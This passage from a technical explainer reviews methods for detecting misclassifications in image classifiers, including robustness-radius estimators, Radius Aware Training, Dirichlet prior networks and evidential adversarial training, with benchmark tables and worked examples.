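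In a linear model with two classes, the radius adds nothing to the softmax score because both rank all inputs identically. If the model's score is $z=w\cdot x$, changing every pixel by at most $r$ changes $z$ by at most $r\sum_i|w_i|$. The radius is therefore $|z|/\sum_i|w_i|$, and the divisor is the same for every input. In the earlier logistic example, with weights $(2,-1)$ and a score of 1.5, the radius is 0.5. In a deep network, the slope varies from input to input, so two inputs with the same logits can have different radii. With two classes, any advantage of the radius over the softmax score has to come from this variation.

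### Two ways to estimate it

Computing the exact radius of a large network is intractable. Yan and Weng's two estimators search along a single direction, the one that FGSM would use if the predicted class were the true label:

$$
d=\operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta,x,\hat y)\big).
$$

The first estimator, RR-BS, uses binary search. It doubles the step along $d$ until the predicted class changes, then repeatedly halves the interval that contains the change. For example, if the class is unchanged at 0.016 but different at 0.032, it tests 0.024 next. The search takes one backward pass and 25 forward passes.

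The second, RR-Fast, avoids the search by treating the logits as straight lines. Let $h_i(t)$ be the logit of class $i$ at $x+td$. The gap between the predicted class and a rival $i$ is then approximately

$$
h_{\hat y}(t)-h_i(t)\approx\big[h_{\hat y}(0)-h_i(0)\big]+t\,\big[h'_{\hat y}(0)-h'_i(0)\big],
$$

which reaches zero at

$$
t_i=\frac{h_{\hat y}(0)-h_i(0)}{h'_i(0)-h'_{\hat y}(0)}.
$$

If the denominator is zero or negative, the gap is not closing and the method ignores that rival. The estimated radius is the smallest remaining $t_i$. (The paper's formula has the two slopes in the opposite order, apparently a misprint.)

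The second most probable class is not always the nearest one. Suppose the predicted class's logit is 1.0 above class A's and 0.6 above class B's, and the slopes of the three logits are −20 for the predicted class, +30 for A and −10 for B. The gap to A shrinks by 50 per unit of $t$ and closes at $1.0/50=0.02$, while the gap to B shrinks by 10 per unit and closes at $0.6/10=0.06$.

RR-Fast computes the slopes by running the network again at $x+0.01d$ and dividing each logit's change by 0.01. The whole estimate takes one backward pass and two forward passes.

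Both estimates are rough. If the class changes at some point along $d$, the true radius can't be larger than the distance to that point, but another direction might reach the boundary sooner. Yan and Weng compared their estimators with two slower existing attacks, FAB and DeepFool, which look for the smallest perturbation more carefully. All the scores in this table come from wide residual networks trained on CIFAR-10 with Yan and Weng's method.

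| Score | AUROC | Images per second |
|---|---|---|
| Largest softmax probability | 0.937 | 952 |
| RR-Fast | 0.957 | 825 |
| RR-BS with FGSM | 0.959 | 60 |
| DeepFool | 0.958 | 6 |
| FAB | 0.963 | 18 |
| RR-BS with PGD | 0.965 | 9 |

More careful searches improve the ranking slightly but are much slower. RR-Fast gets most of the improvement and is only 13% slower than the softmax score, which is surprising because it needs an additional forward pass and a backward pass. In their main comparison, Yan and Weng also preprocess the input for the softmax score, which requires a backward pass too. If the timing includes that step, the slowdown relative to a plain softmax score would be larger.

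### An earlier score from the same kind of search

Alarab and Prakoonwit (2021), in *Adversarial Attack for Uncertainty Estimation*, had already used adversarial perturbations to flag errors in two-class classifiers. Their method, MC-AA, arbitrarily gives every input the label 0 and computes the FGSM direction once. It then moves the input both ways along this direction in about 20 evenly spaced steps and records the network's output at each one. The choice of label doesn't matter, because with two classes the other label would give the opposite direction, which the steps also cover.

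The uncertainty score is the mutual information of these outputs, computed with the same formula as an ensemble's knowledge uncertainty. But all the outputs come from one network, so the score measures how much that network's prediction changes near the input, not whether another network would disagree.

Alarab and Prakoonwit tested MC-AA on illicit Bitcoin transactions and fraudulent Ethereum accounts. On the Bitcoin data, its AUROC for detecting errors was 0.80, compared with at most 0.75 for Monte Carlo dropout and two other methods. It caught more errors than the others but also flagged more correct predictions, which the researchers consider a good trade-off because a person can review the flagged cases. On the Ethereum data, its AUROC was 0.88, again the highest. They did not compare MC-AA with the softmax probability, so it is unclear whether the repeated passes were worth the extra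 computation.

### A larger radius does not separate errors

Adversarial training moves the boundary away from the training points. Yan and Weng tested whether this improves a radius-based monitor, using an 18-layer residual network (ResNet18) and a perturbation budget of 0.001, about a thirtieth of the usual 8/255. They also tried the reverse, training on inputs altered to *lower* the loss. The table gives median radii in units of 0.0001.

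| Training | Radius, right predictions | Radius, wrong predictions | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 8.91 | 1.67 | 0.8293 |
| Adversarial | 33.38 | 4.91 | 0.8249 |
| Reversed | 2.49 | 0.45 | 0.8246 |

Adversarial training nearly quadrupled the median radius of correct predictions and nearly tripled that of incorrect ones, but the AUROC did not improve. Yan and Weng attribute this to the training treating both groups alike. AUROC depends only on the order of the radii, so multiplying all of them by four would leave it unchanged.

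The medians did move further apart, and their ratio rose from 5.3 to 6.8, but this too can happen without changing the order of the predictions by radius. Suppose three right predictions have radii of 3, 9 and 12, and three wrong ones have 1, 2 and 10. The right prediction has the larger radius in seven of the nine possible pairs. If training changes the radii to 5, 36 and 50 for the right predictions and 3, 4 and 40 for the wrong ones, the ratio of the medians doubles from 4.5 to 9. The count is still seven out of nine, because the wrong prediction with the largest radius also moved outwards, from 10 to 40.

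### Radius Aware Training

Yan and Weng therefore designed Radius Aware Training (RAT), which treats the two groups differently. During training the labels are known, so the method can check whether the network currently classifies each input correctly:

$$
L_{\text{RAT}}=
\begin{cases}
\displaystyle\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon} L(\theta,x+\delta,y) & \text{if } \hat y(x)=y,\\[2mm]
\displaystyle\min_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon} L(\theta,x+\delta,y) & \text{if } \hat y(x)\ne y.
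\end{cases}
$$

Training perturbs each input to change the loss as much as possible within the budget, raising it if the network classifies the input correctly and lowering it if not. One FGSM step approximates this perturbation, with a plus sign to raise the loss and a minus sign to lower it. Training minimizes the sum of the losses on the perturbed and original inputs.

The helpful perturbation can carry a slightly misclassified input across the boundary to the correct side, where its loss is lower. Training then does less to correct such mild errors, but still penalizes errors far from the boundary. It may also reward steep input gradients around errors, because FGSM training's implicit penalty on steepness still applies to correct predictions but changes sign for wrong ones. Since the radius is roughly the logit gap divided by the steepness, this reward should shrink the radii of errors.

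### Comparison with other methods

Yan and Weng compared RAT with the softmax score and several published methods, three of which need some explanation.

*Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks* (Liang, Li and Srikant, 2017) introduced ODIN, a method designed to detect unfamiliar images, not misclassifications. ODIN applies temperature scaling and shifts each pixel slightly in the direction that *raises* the largest softmax probability, then uses the new probability as the score. Liang and colleagues found that this shift can have a stronger effect on familiar images than on unfamiliar ones.

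DOCTOR (Granese, Romanelli and colleagues, 2021) uses the whole predictive distribution. Its main version adds up the squared class probabilities and treats a larger sum as higher confidence. This can rank predictions differently from the radius. For example, probabilities of 0.6, 0.4 and 0 give a sum of 0.52, while 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2 give 0.44, so DOCTOR assigns the first prediction higher confidence. But the logit gap to the nearest rival is 0.41 in the first case and 1.10 in the second, so the second input has the larger radius if the slopes are equal.

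*OpenMix* (Zhu, Cheng and colleagues, 2023) trains the network with additional images from unrelated classes. The paper first tests an older method, which trains the network to give every class the same probability on such images. This lowered the network's confidence in its correct predictions and made errors harder to detect. OpenMix instead adds a "reject" class and blends the unrelated images with training images. A blend that is 70% cat is labelled 0.7 "cat" and 0.3 "reject". For the CIFAR datasets, OpenMix uses 300,000 additional images, six times the size of the training set, while RAT needs none.

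The table gives the AUROC for each method. WRN-28 is a wide residual network with 28 layers, and the number after "ResNet" is also the number of layers.

| Method | CIFAR-10, WRN-28 | CIFAR-10, ResNet110 | CIFAR-100, WRN-28 | CIFAR-100, ResNet110 | ImageNet, ResNet50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 0.8980 | 0.9238 | 0.8665 | 0.8462 | 0.8644 |
| ODIN | 0.9132 | 0.9258 | 0.8730 | 0.8513 | 0.8644 |
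| DOCTOR | 0.8868 | 0.9191 | 0.8707 | 0.8500 | 0.8641 |
| OpenMix | 0.9548 | 0.9208 | 0.9018 | 0.8660 | 0.8674 |
| RAT, RR-BS score | 0.9585 | 0.9480 | 0.8928 | 0.8635 | 0.8465 |
| RAT, softmax score | 0.9373 | 0.9412 | 0.8935 | 0.8693 | 0.8679 |

RAT with the better of its two scores beats the softmax baseline everywhere and is competitive with OpenMix, which uses extra data. On the RAT-trained networks, however, the radius itself ranks errors clearly better than the softmax score only on CIFAR-10. The two are about equal on CIFAR-100, where the radius is slightly worse on AUROC but slightly better on AURC. On ImageNet, the radius is worse than even the ordinary network's softmax score.

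On CIFAR-10 with ResNet110, RAT cut the AURC by 29%, from 5.09 to 3.60 (multiplied by 1,000), but accuracy fell from 96.40% to 95.68%. The AUGRC, calculated from these accuracies and the AUROC values, is 3.3 for the ordinary network and 3.1 for RAT. Errors are easier to detect with RAT, but there are more of them, so the rate of silent failures hardly changes. With WRN-28, where accuracy stayed the same, AUGRC falls by more than half, from 2.7 to 1.3.

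The ImageNet comparison may also favour RAT. Yan and Weng trained a pretrained network for another 80 epochs (passes through the data), which raised accuracy from 76.20% to 77.29%. They do not say whether the baseline network had the same extra training. Most of RAT's gain in AUGRC on ImageNet comes from this higher accuracy.

Rounding may explain part of the radius's success on CIFAR-10. Yan and Weng report the share of correct predictions that a monitor rejects when it must catch 95% of the errors. For DOCTOR with ResNet110, this share averages 80.87% over three runs, with a standard deviation of 33.14 points. Two runs at 100% and one at 42.6% would give exactly these figures, and the same pattern fits DOCTOR's result with WRN-28. A share of 100% means that more than 5% of the errors are tied at the highest score, so the monitor can catch 95% of them only by rejecting every prediction.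 Such ties can arise when probabilities round to 1, a problem Jaeger and colleagues found on very accurate networks, but a badly chosen temperature could also cause them. The softmax baseline may have a milder form of the problem. The radius depends on logits, which do not round to 1, so the comparison should be repeated with 64-bit arithmetic.

Another distance score shows a similar difference between CIFAR and ImageNet. *Fast Decision Boundary based Out-of-Distribution Detector* (2023) measures the distance to the decision boundary in the network's last internal representation (its features) instead of in the pixels. Only one linear layer follows the features, so the distance has an exact formula. *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* (2025) gives the distance to the boundary with class $k$ as the logit gap between the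 predicted class and class $k$, divided by the length of the difference between their weight vectors. Features far from the training average tend to be farther from the boundary, which would make unfamiliar inputs look safe, so the method divides the distance to the boundary by the distance from that average.

Shin and Kim (2026), in *A Canary in the Neural Mine*, tested this score on misclassifications in distorted and otherwise shifted images. It beat the softmax score on CIFAR-100 with an 18-layer network, with an AUROC of 0.8007 against 0.7915, but did worse on ImageNet with a vision transformer, at 0.8150 against 0.8537. Its AUROC matched or beat that of the softmax score in only 40 of 385 test conditions across five ImageNet networks. Shin and Kim conclude that distances between classes mostly repeat information that the softmax probability already contains. The linear example above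 shows why this is likely in feature space, where the divisor for any pair of classes is the same for every input. Distance in pixel space also depends on how quickly the features change with the input, so it could contain more information, but Yan and Weng's ImageNet result shows no advantage.

### How many training errors are left to learn from?

RAT differs from ordinary adversarial training only on inputs that the network misclassifies during training. Zhu and colleagues point out that few or no such inputs may remain, because deep networks often fit their training sets almost perfectly. Granese and colleagues make a similar point about training a separate error detector. For example, a network that correctly classifies 99.9% of CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images makes 50 errors. With Yan and Weng's batches of 128 images, only about one batch in eight would contain an error, and training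 on the other batches would be ordinary adversarial training.

Yan and Weng do not report how many errors remained. They also trained with Mixup, which blends pairs of training images and their labels. Blended images are harder to fit, so Mixup probably left more errors, although the RAT formula doesn't define a correct prediction for an image with two labels. ImageNet networks usually fit their training data less closely, which should give RAT more errors to learn from, but the radius performed worst on ImageNet.

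The most direct evidence comes from an experiment in which Yan and Weng trained four versions of WRN-28 on CIFAR-10, changing only the training objective, and used the RR-BS radius as the score.

| Training | AUROC | AURC × 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.9261 ± 0.0053 | 4.08 ± 0.27 |
| Adversarial | 0.9548 ± 0.0069 | 1.88 ± 0.48 |
| Reversed | 0.9503 ± 0.0077 | 2.54 ± 0.61 |
| RAT | 0.9585 ± 0.0034 | 1.60 ± 0.19 |

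Ordinary adversarial training accounts for almost 90% of RAT's improvement in AUROC, and the remaining difference is smaller than the spread between runs. One would expect this if few training errors were left. However, the result conflicts with the ResNet18 experiment that motivated RAT, in which adversarial training did not improve AUROC.

Reversed training also did nearly as well, although it alters correct predictions in the opposite direction. The benefit may come from something all three methods share, such as training on a second, slightly altered copy of each image, or Mixup if the ordinary network was trained without it. Mixup alone can't explain all of RAT's results, because in the main comparison it lowered the AUROC of ResNet110 on CIFAR-10 to 0.8987, while RAT raised it. Training a version on random perturbations, as in the deep-ensembles experiment on MNIST, would help to settle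 this.

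## What should a network be trained to predict on a perturbed input?

Radius Aware Training changes the direction of some perturbations, but like the deep-ensembles recipe and standard adversarial training, it still trains the network to predict the original label on the altered image with full confidence. A method could instead train the network to give lower confidence on the altered image, or the same confidence as on the clean one, and this choice affects what a monitor can detect from the output.

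The table lists four targets for an image from a ten-class dataset, altered by the full perturbation budget. The last column gives the decision of a monitor that thresholds the largest probability, assuming the network has learned the target perfectly.

| Target for the altered image | Probability of the correct class | Monitor's decision |
|---|---|---|
| The original label | 1 | Accept |
| A distribution that flattens as the perturbation grows | 0.10 | Reject |
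| The correct class with raised uncertainty | 0.18 | Reject |
| The same distribution as for the clean image | Same as clean | Same as clean |

Training on the original label gives the monitor fewer errors to catch, because the network classifies more altered images correctly. But the label does not indicate that an altered image is doubtful, so the network's confidence falls only where training fails to fit the label.

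### Confidence that falls with the size of the perturbation

Stutz, Hein and Schiele chose low confidence as the target in *Confidence-Calibrated Adversarial Training* (2019). A target of this kind mixes the original label with the uniform distribution, which gives each of $K$ classes a probability of $1/K$:

$$
t(\delta)=\lambda(\delta)\,(\text{original label})+\big(1-\lambda(\delta)\big)\,(\text{uniform}).
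$$

The weight $\lambda$ is 1 for an unchanged image and falls towards 0 as the perturbation $\delta$ approaches the budget.

In the earlier example, the training inputs are at 0 with label A and at 0.06 with label B. With a budget of 0.04, standard adversarial training keeps these labels and pushes the network towards a probability of one half everywhere between 0.02 and 0.04. If $\lambda$ instead falls linearly with the size of the perturbation, the first input's target at 0.025 gives A a probability of 0.69 and the second's gives it 0.44. If both targets count equally, the log loss is lowest at their average, 0.56, so the network still favours the nearer label. Its confidence falls from 1 at each training input to 0.5 halfway between them.

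Confidence then behaves like a measure of distance from the training data. This could help a monitor catch ordinary errors as well as attacks, since many misclassified inputs lie between classes. However, the target depends only on the size of the perturbation, so correct and wrong predictions in the same place get the same low confidence.

Stutz, Hein and Schiele report that their method made networks more accurate than standard adversarial training did. They trained only on perturbations measured by the max norm, but rejecting low-confidence predictions also improved robustness to attacks not used in training, such as larger perturbations or ones measured by a different norm. A likely reason is that low confidence remains a sensible output however much an image is perturbed, whereas the original label eventually becomes wrong. These gains depend on the monitor, whose threshold is set in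 the evaluation so that 95% or 98% of correct predictions pass. The system therefore also rejects 5% or 2% of its correct answers.

### Networks that output a Dirichlet distribution

With ordinary class probabilities, a method can lower the network's confidence only by flattening the probabilities themselves. An altered image then looks the same to a monitor as a clean but ambiguous one. A Dirichlet network can distinguish them in principle, because it outputs a distribution over class probabilities. It gives each class $c$ a positive parameter $\alpha_c$, and the density of a set of class probabilities $p$ is

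$$
\mathrm{Dir}(p\mid\alpha)\ \propto\ \prod_c p_c^{\alpha_c-1},\qquad S=\sum_c\alpha_c,\qquad \bar p_c=\frac{\alpha_c}{S}.
$$

The averages $\bar p_c$ are the network's class probabilities, and $S$ is the strength of the Dirichlet distribution. When every parameter is 1, all sets of class probabilities are equally likely. Large parameters concentrate the density around the average, and parameters below 1 push it into the corners, where one class has nearly all the probability. The distribution acts as an ensemble with infinitely many members, and the formulas that split an ensemble's uncertainty apply to it without sampling.

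Two sets of parameters with the same averages can differ greatly in strength:

| | (2, 1, 1) | (200, 100, 100) |
|---|---|---|
| Class probabilities | 0.50, 0.25, 0.25 | 0.50, 0.25, 0.25 |
| Strength | 4 | 400 |
| Standard deviation of the first probability | 0.22 | 0.025 |
| Total uncertainty (nats) | 1.0397 | 1.0397 |
| Data uncertainty (nats) | 0.8333 | 1.0372 |
| Knowledge uncertainty (nats) | 0.2064 | 0.0025 |

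The second network output indicates with high confidence that the image is ambiguous, whereas the first is closer to a guess. A monitor that thresholds entropy (total uncertainty) or the largest probability can't distinguish the two. As with an ensemble, it doesn't need to distinguish them to detect misclassifications, because both predictions have a 50% chance of being wrong if the class probabilities are right.

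An ordinary softmax classifier can be treated as a Dirichlet network. Malinin and Gales point out in *Predictive Uncertainty Estimation via Prior Networks* (2018) that if $\alpha_c=e^{z_c}$ for logits $z_c$, then $\bar p$ is exactly the softmax output. Adding 4.61 to every logit multiplies every parameter by about 100, which turns (2, 1, 1) into about (200, 100, 100) but leaves the probabilities unchanged. Cross-entropy, the usual loss, depends only on the probabilities, so it does not determine the strength.

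To give the strength a meaning, they trained what they call a prior network on two kinds of images. The target was a Dirichlet distribution concentrated near the correct class for familiar images, and a flat one, with every parameter equal to 1, for images from another dataset. For CIFAR-10, they took the unfamiliar images from CIFAR-100.

They tested misclassification detection directly. The table gives their CIFAR-10 results in per cent. The confidence score is the largest probability, and errors are the positive class for the area under the precision–recall curve.

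| Network | Error rate | AUROC | Area under precision–recall curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 8.0 | 92.4 | 48.7 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 8.0 | 92.5 | 48.4 |
| Prior network | 8.5 | 92.2 | 52.7 |

*Predictive Uncertainty Estimation via Prior Networks* concludes that the prior network consistently outperforms the other two, but on CIFAR-10 this holds only for the precision–recall area. Part of that gain comes from the prior network's higher error rate, since precision rises when there are more errors to find. If the ordinary network also had an error rate of 8.5% and ranked its errors as well as it does now, its area would rise by about 1.5 points. The AUGRC calculated from these figures (multiplied by 100) is 0.97 for the prior network and 0.88 for the ordinary one, so slightly more errors would go undetected with the prior network. On MNIST the prior network ranked errors better, with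 an AUROC of 99.0% against 98.0%, but again made more of them.

The prior network's additional information did not help detect misclassifications. Its best score on both datasets was the largest probability, and its worst was differential entropy, which measures how spread out the Dirichlet distribution is and had an AUROC of 90.9% on CIFAR-10 and 92.9% on MNIST. Differential entropy was more useful for recognising unfamiliar images, with an AUROC of 98.5% for telling CIFAR-10 images from house numbers. But the prior network's largest probability reached 98.1% on the same test, compared with 90.1% for the ordinary network's, so most of the gain came from training on unfamiliar images and little from using differential entropy.

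### Why the direction of the divergence matters

A prior network learns by reducing the Kullback–Leibler divergence between its Dirichlet distribution and a target. This divergence is asymmetric. The forward form, $\mathrm{KL}(\text{target}\,\|\,\text{network})$, heavily penalises low density where the target's is high, while the reverse form, $\mathrm{KL}(\text{network}\,\|\,\text{target})$, penalises density where the target has little. The 2018 method used the forward form, but a year later Malinin and Gales argued that this trains the network to predict the wrong distribution for ambiguous images.

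Their target gives the correct class a parameter of $\beta+1$ and every other class a parameter of 1, with $\beta$ set by hand, typically to 100. Suppose there are three classes and a certain kind of image is labelled A half the time and B the other half. The target is then (101, 1, 1) for half of these images and (1, 101, 1) for the rest. Averaged over the two labels, the forward loss equals, up to a constant, the divergence from an equal mixture of the two targets:

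$$
\tfrac12\,\mathrm{Dir}(101,1,1)+\tfrac12\,\mathrm{Dir}(1,101,1).
$$

This mixture has one peak near certainty about A and another near certainty about B, with almost nothing between them. A Dirichlet distribution can cover both peaks only by spreading into the corners. The Dirichlet with the lowest forward divergence has parameters of about (0.28, 0.28, 0.17), which sum to a strength of 0.73. The flat target for unfamiliar images has a strength of 3, so a monitor that thresholds strength would rank this familiar image as less familiar than an unfamiliar one. The fitted Dirichlet also gives the third class a probability of 23%, although that class never occurs.

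The reverse form averages the logarithms of the targets instead:

$$
\tfrac12\log\mathrm{Dir}(p\mid101,1,1)+\tfrac12\log\mathrm{Dir}(p\mid1,101,1)=50\log p_1+50\log p_2+\text{constant}.
$$

The right-hand side is the logarithm of a single Dirichlet density with parameters (51, 51, 1). The density has one peak, halfway between A and B, and a strength of 103, as high as for an unambiguous image. The network can match this density exactly, and it then predicts with high confidence that the image is ambiguous.

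Malinin and Gales confirmed this difference on an artificial dataset with three overlapping classes. With forward training, knowledge uncertainty was higher along the class boundaries than outside the training data. With reverse training, it was low throughout the training data and high outside it.

The change also made the networks better classifiers. The table gives error rates in per cent, averaged over five runs except for the ensemble.

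| Dataset | Ordinary network | Forward | Reverse | Ensemble of five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 8.0 | 14.7 | 7.5 | 6.6 |
| CIFAR-100 | 30.4 | Training failed | 28.1 | 26.9 |
| TinyImageNet (200 classes) | 41.7 | Training failed | 40.3 | 36.9 |

The forward method looks worse here than in the 2018 paper, where its error rate on CIFAR-10 was 8.5%. It needs an additional cross-entropy loss to classify well, and these experiments left that loss out. On both CIFAR datasets, the reverse-trained networks also saw images from another dataset, which the ordinary networks did not. On TinyImageNet, the reverse-trained network saw no such images and still did slightly better than the ordinary network, so the additional data can't explain the whole gain. The ensemble was more accurate on all three datasets but required five times the computation.

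This paper has no test of misclassification detection, so the best evidence on that question remains the 2018 table, which comes from forward training.

### The correct class, but with low strength

Malinin and Gales also used Dirichlet targets for adversarial training. They first treated adversarial examples as another kind of unfamiliar image. In *Prior Networks for Detection of Adversarial Attacks* (2018), they trained a prior network on FGSM examples alongside the CIFAR-100 images, with the flat distribution as the target. The error rate on clean CIFAR-10 images was 8.2%, compared with 8.5% without the adversarial examples and 8.0% for an ordinary network, so this training did little harm. However, the flat target favours no class, so the network does not learn the correct answer for an altered image.

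Reverse training allowed a target that keeps the class. In what Malinin and Gales call a generalisation of adversarial training, $\beta$ is 100 for clean images and 1 for altered ones. With ten classes, the two targets are

$$
\text{clean: }(101,1,\dots,1),\ S=110,\ \bar p_y=0.92;\qquad
\text{altered: }(2,1,\dots,1),\ S=11,\ \bar p_y=0.18 .
$$

The target for an altered image still gives the correct class $y$ the highest probability, but both that probability and the strength are low. With three classes, the target would be (2, 1, 1), the guess in the earlier table.

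To make an altered image, the method picks a wrong class at random and takes one FGSM step towards a confident prediction of that class. The step size is drawn from half of a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 30 on the 0 to 255 pixel scale. Many steps are therefore small, and a barely changed image gets a target quite different from the original's. If the network can't distinguish the two images, it learns a weighted average of the two targets' parameters. Malinin and Gales gave the loss on altered images 30 times the weight of the loss on clean ones, so the average for the correct class would be $(101+30\times2)/31\approx5.2$, much closer to the altered image's 2 than to the clean image's 101. The effective target thus becomes less certain as the perturbation grows, as in confidence-calibrated adversarial training, but here this results from the averaging rather than an explicit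 rule.

A monitor on such a network can reject an altered image and still pass on the predicted class, for example as a suggestion to a doctor who will look at the scan anyway. But it also rejects altered images that the network classifies correctly, and these are false alarms if the perturbation is harmless noise and not an attack. Malinin and Gales tested whether the method detects attacks, including ones designed to leave the uncertainty unchanged, but not whether it detects errors on clean images.

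### The same distribution as on the clean image

The fourth target avoids those false alarms by requiring the same output for the altered image as for the clean one. Virtual adversarial training already did this with class probabilities, as do IKL-AT and TRADES, two methods in the benchmark by Sournac and colleagues. TRADES balances accuracy on clean images against consistency under attack. Sournac and colleagues' own method, evidential adversarial training (EV-AT), applies the idea to the parameters of a Dirichlet distribution.

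EV-AT uses an evidential network, a Dirichlet network that outputs a non-negative amount of evidence $e_c$ for each class and sets $\alpha_c=e_c+1$. With no evidence, all parameters are 1 and the distribution is flat. The first part of the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the Dirichlet distribution gives the correct label, averaged over all possible class probabilities:

$$
-\log\int p_y\,\mathrm{Dir}(p\mid\alpha)\,dp=-\log\frac{\alpha_y}{S}.
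$$

This is ordinary cross-entropy applied to $\bar p$. But since no parameter can fall below 1, the network can assign a high probability to a class only if the strength is also high. In a ten-class problem, a probability of 0.99 requires at least 890 units of evidence for the correct class, and so a strength of at least 900.

The second part of the loss penalises evidence for incorrect classes. It sets the correct class's parameter to 1 and penalises the divergence of the resulting distribution from the flat distribution. For parameters (12, 5, 1) and a label of the first class, it compares (1, 5, 1) with (1, 1, 1), so it penalises only the evidence for the second class. On an ambiguous image, whichever of the possible labels is given, it penalises the evidence for the others.

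Adversarial examples enter through a third term, called alignment. Write $\eta_c=\log\alpha_c$. The softmax of these log-parameters is $\bar p$, so they behave like logits. For each training image, EV-AT proceeds as follows:

1. Compute the log-parameters $\eta$ of the clean image.
2. Start from a random point within the perturbation budget and use PGD to find the altered image whose log-parameters $\eta'$ differ most from $\eta$.
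3. Adjust the network to reduce the two evidence losses on the clean image plus a multiple of the difference between $\eta$ and $\eta'$.

The measure of difference is the same as in IKL-AT. The label affects only the loss on the clean image. Step 2 searches for any large change in the output, so it can find an image whose class stays the same while its uncertainty changes.

Aligning logarithms limits changes in both the strength and the probabilities. If no log-parameter moves by more than $\rho$, then

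$$
|\log S'-\log S|\le\rho\qquad\text{and}\qquad|\log\bar p'_c-\log\bar p_c|\le 2\rho\ \text{ for every class } c.
$$

In the proof, each parameter is multiplied by a factor between $e^{-\rho}$ and $e^{\rho}$, so their sum, the strength, changes by a factor in the same range. Each probability is a parameter divided by the strength. At worst these two change in opposite directions, so the probability changes by a factor between $e^{-2\rho}$ and $e^{2\rho}$. With parameters (200, 100, 100) and $\rho=0.1$, the strength stays between 362 and 442. The bound keeps the first probability between 0.41 and 0.61, though it can actually only range from 0.45 to 0.55.

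Sournac and colleagues extend the argument to the monitor, which rejects predictions with high entropy. An attack can't change the monitor's decision if the image's entropy is farther from the threshold than the attack can move it. The guarantee is loose, because when 5% of the probability moves between ten classes, their bound allows the entropy to change by up to 0.31 nats, out of a possible range of 2.30. It also depends on $\rho$ being small, which training encourages but doesn't ensure on new images.

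If the network confidently misclassifies a clean image, alignment trains it to be equally confident about altered versions of that image. Alignment therefore protects the monitor against attacks that turn a correct prediction into a confident error, but it doesn't help expose errors the network already makes on clean images.

### What the evidential version gains

On CIFAR-10 with the larger network, EV-AT had an average accuracy of 71.84% over clean images and images under AutoAttack, and an AUGRC of 6.52 (multiplied by 100). The best of the six existing methods, TRADES-AWP, had 70.29% and 7.68. TRADES-AWP combines TRADES with adversarial weight perturbation (AWP), which also alters the network's weights during training to raise the loss. EV-AT had the best average AUGRC under all four kinds of data augmentation. It still outperformed IKL-AT when perturbations were limited by their total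 (Euclidean) size instead of by the largest change to any pixel, with an accuracy of 82.96% against 81.37% and an AUGRC of 2.49 against 3.56.

The next table shows ranking and accuracy separately for clean images and simple augmentation. The AUROC values are approximate because they are calculated from the averages in the first two columns using the AUGRC formula.

| Training | Accuracy | AUGRC | AUROC |
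|---|---|---|---|
| Standard adversarial | 85.1 | 2.79 | 87 |
| TRADES-AWP | 84.9 | 3.58 | 81 |
| EV-AT | 88.2 | 2.20 | 86 |

EV-AT ranks its errors much better than TRADES-AWP does, but about as well as standard adversarial training. By the same calculation, it is two points behind standard adversarial training with one of the other augmentations and one point ahead with another. EV-AT therefore has a lower rate of silent failures than standard adversarial training because it makes fewer errors. That is still an achievement, because IKL-AT and TRADES-AWP became more robust but worse at ranking their errors, and EV-AT largely avoided this. A monitor would let fewer errors through with EV-AT than with any of the six other methods. On clean images, it would probably still do better with an ordinary network, whose AUGRC was roughly estimated earlier at 0.45.

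Sournac and colleagues also removed or replaced parts of the method one at a time. These figures are for one kind of augmentation, again averaged over clean and attacked images.

| Version | Accuracy | AUGRC |
|---|---|---|
| Full EV-AT | 71.51 | 6.67 |
| Cross-entropy instead of the evidence loss | 69.56 | 7.88 |
| No weight perturbation | 68.46 | 8.21 |
| No alignment | 20.11 | 37.67 |
| Alignment of the parameters themselves | 67.32 | 10.26 |
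| Alignment of the class probabilities | 64.64 | 10.43 |
| Ordinary attack that raises the cross-entropy | 71.26 | 6.38 |

The result for the version without alignment is hard to interpret. Its average of 20.11% means that accuracy on clean images was at most about 40%, even if every attack succeeded. Ordinary networks reach more than 90% on CIFAR-10 without adversarial training, so something must have gone wrong in training beyond a lack of robustness. The settings, including weight perturbation, were presumably chosen for the full method and may not suit a network without alignment. The result shows that this training setup needs alignment, but it doesn't show how much alignment improves a network that trains properly.

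Replacing the evidence loss with cross-entropy is more informative. That version resembles IKL-AT and performs similarly to it (IKL-AT reached 69.11% accuracy and an AUGRC of 8.46 with the same augmentation). Compared with that version, using the evidence loss adds about two points of accuracy and lowers AUGRC by 1.2. Weight perturbation matters even more. Without it, EV-AT has a worse AUGRC than standard adversarial training without weight perturbation (7.93 here), so the evidence loss and alignment are not enough by themselves.

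The attack on the evidence appears to be unnecessary, since training against an ordinary attack gave almost the same accuracy and a slightly better AUGRC. Aligning logarithms clearly helps, even though the monitor's entropy depends only on the class probabilities and aligning those directly did worst. This is probably because logarithms are also sensitive to changes in small probabilities. A rise from 0.001 to 0.01 is a tenfold change on a logarithmic scale but a very small one on a linear scale, and it may be the first sign of an attack pushing the image towards another class.

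### Can a network learn its strength from labels?

Bengs, Hüllermeier and Waegeman object to this family of methods in *On Second-Order Scoring Rules for Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification* (2023). A network trained with a proper scoring rule can learn the true class probabilities because the labels are drawn from them. A Dirichlet network has to learn a distribution over those probabilities, and the training data contain no draws from that distribution. They conclude that there seems to be no strictly proper loss for this task, meaning one whose expected value is lowest only when the network's output faithfully represents its knowledge uncertainty.

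The two Dirichlet distributions from before illustrate the difficulty. Let the true class probabilities be 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25. Jürgens, Meinert and colleagues (2024), in *Is Epistemic Uncertainty Faithfully Represented by Evidential Deep Learning Methods?*, distinguish two ways to build the loss. The inner way averages the class probabilities first and then takes the loss, as EV-AT does. The expected loss is then 1.04 for both (2, 1, 1) and (200, 100, 100), so the data can't favour either. The outer way takes the loss for each possible set of probabilities and averages the losses:

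$$
\mathbb E_{p\sim\mathrm{Dir}(\alpha)}\big[-\log p_y\big].
$$

The expected loss is 1.33 for (2, 1, 1) and 1.04 for (200, 100, 100), and it keeps falling as the strength grows. Training on this loss alone would push the strength up without limit, as if the network had unlimited knowledge, regardless of how much data it had seen. Most of the classification methods that Jürgens and colleagues list are of this kind.

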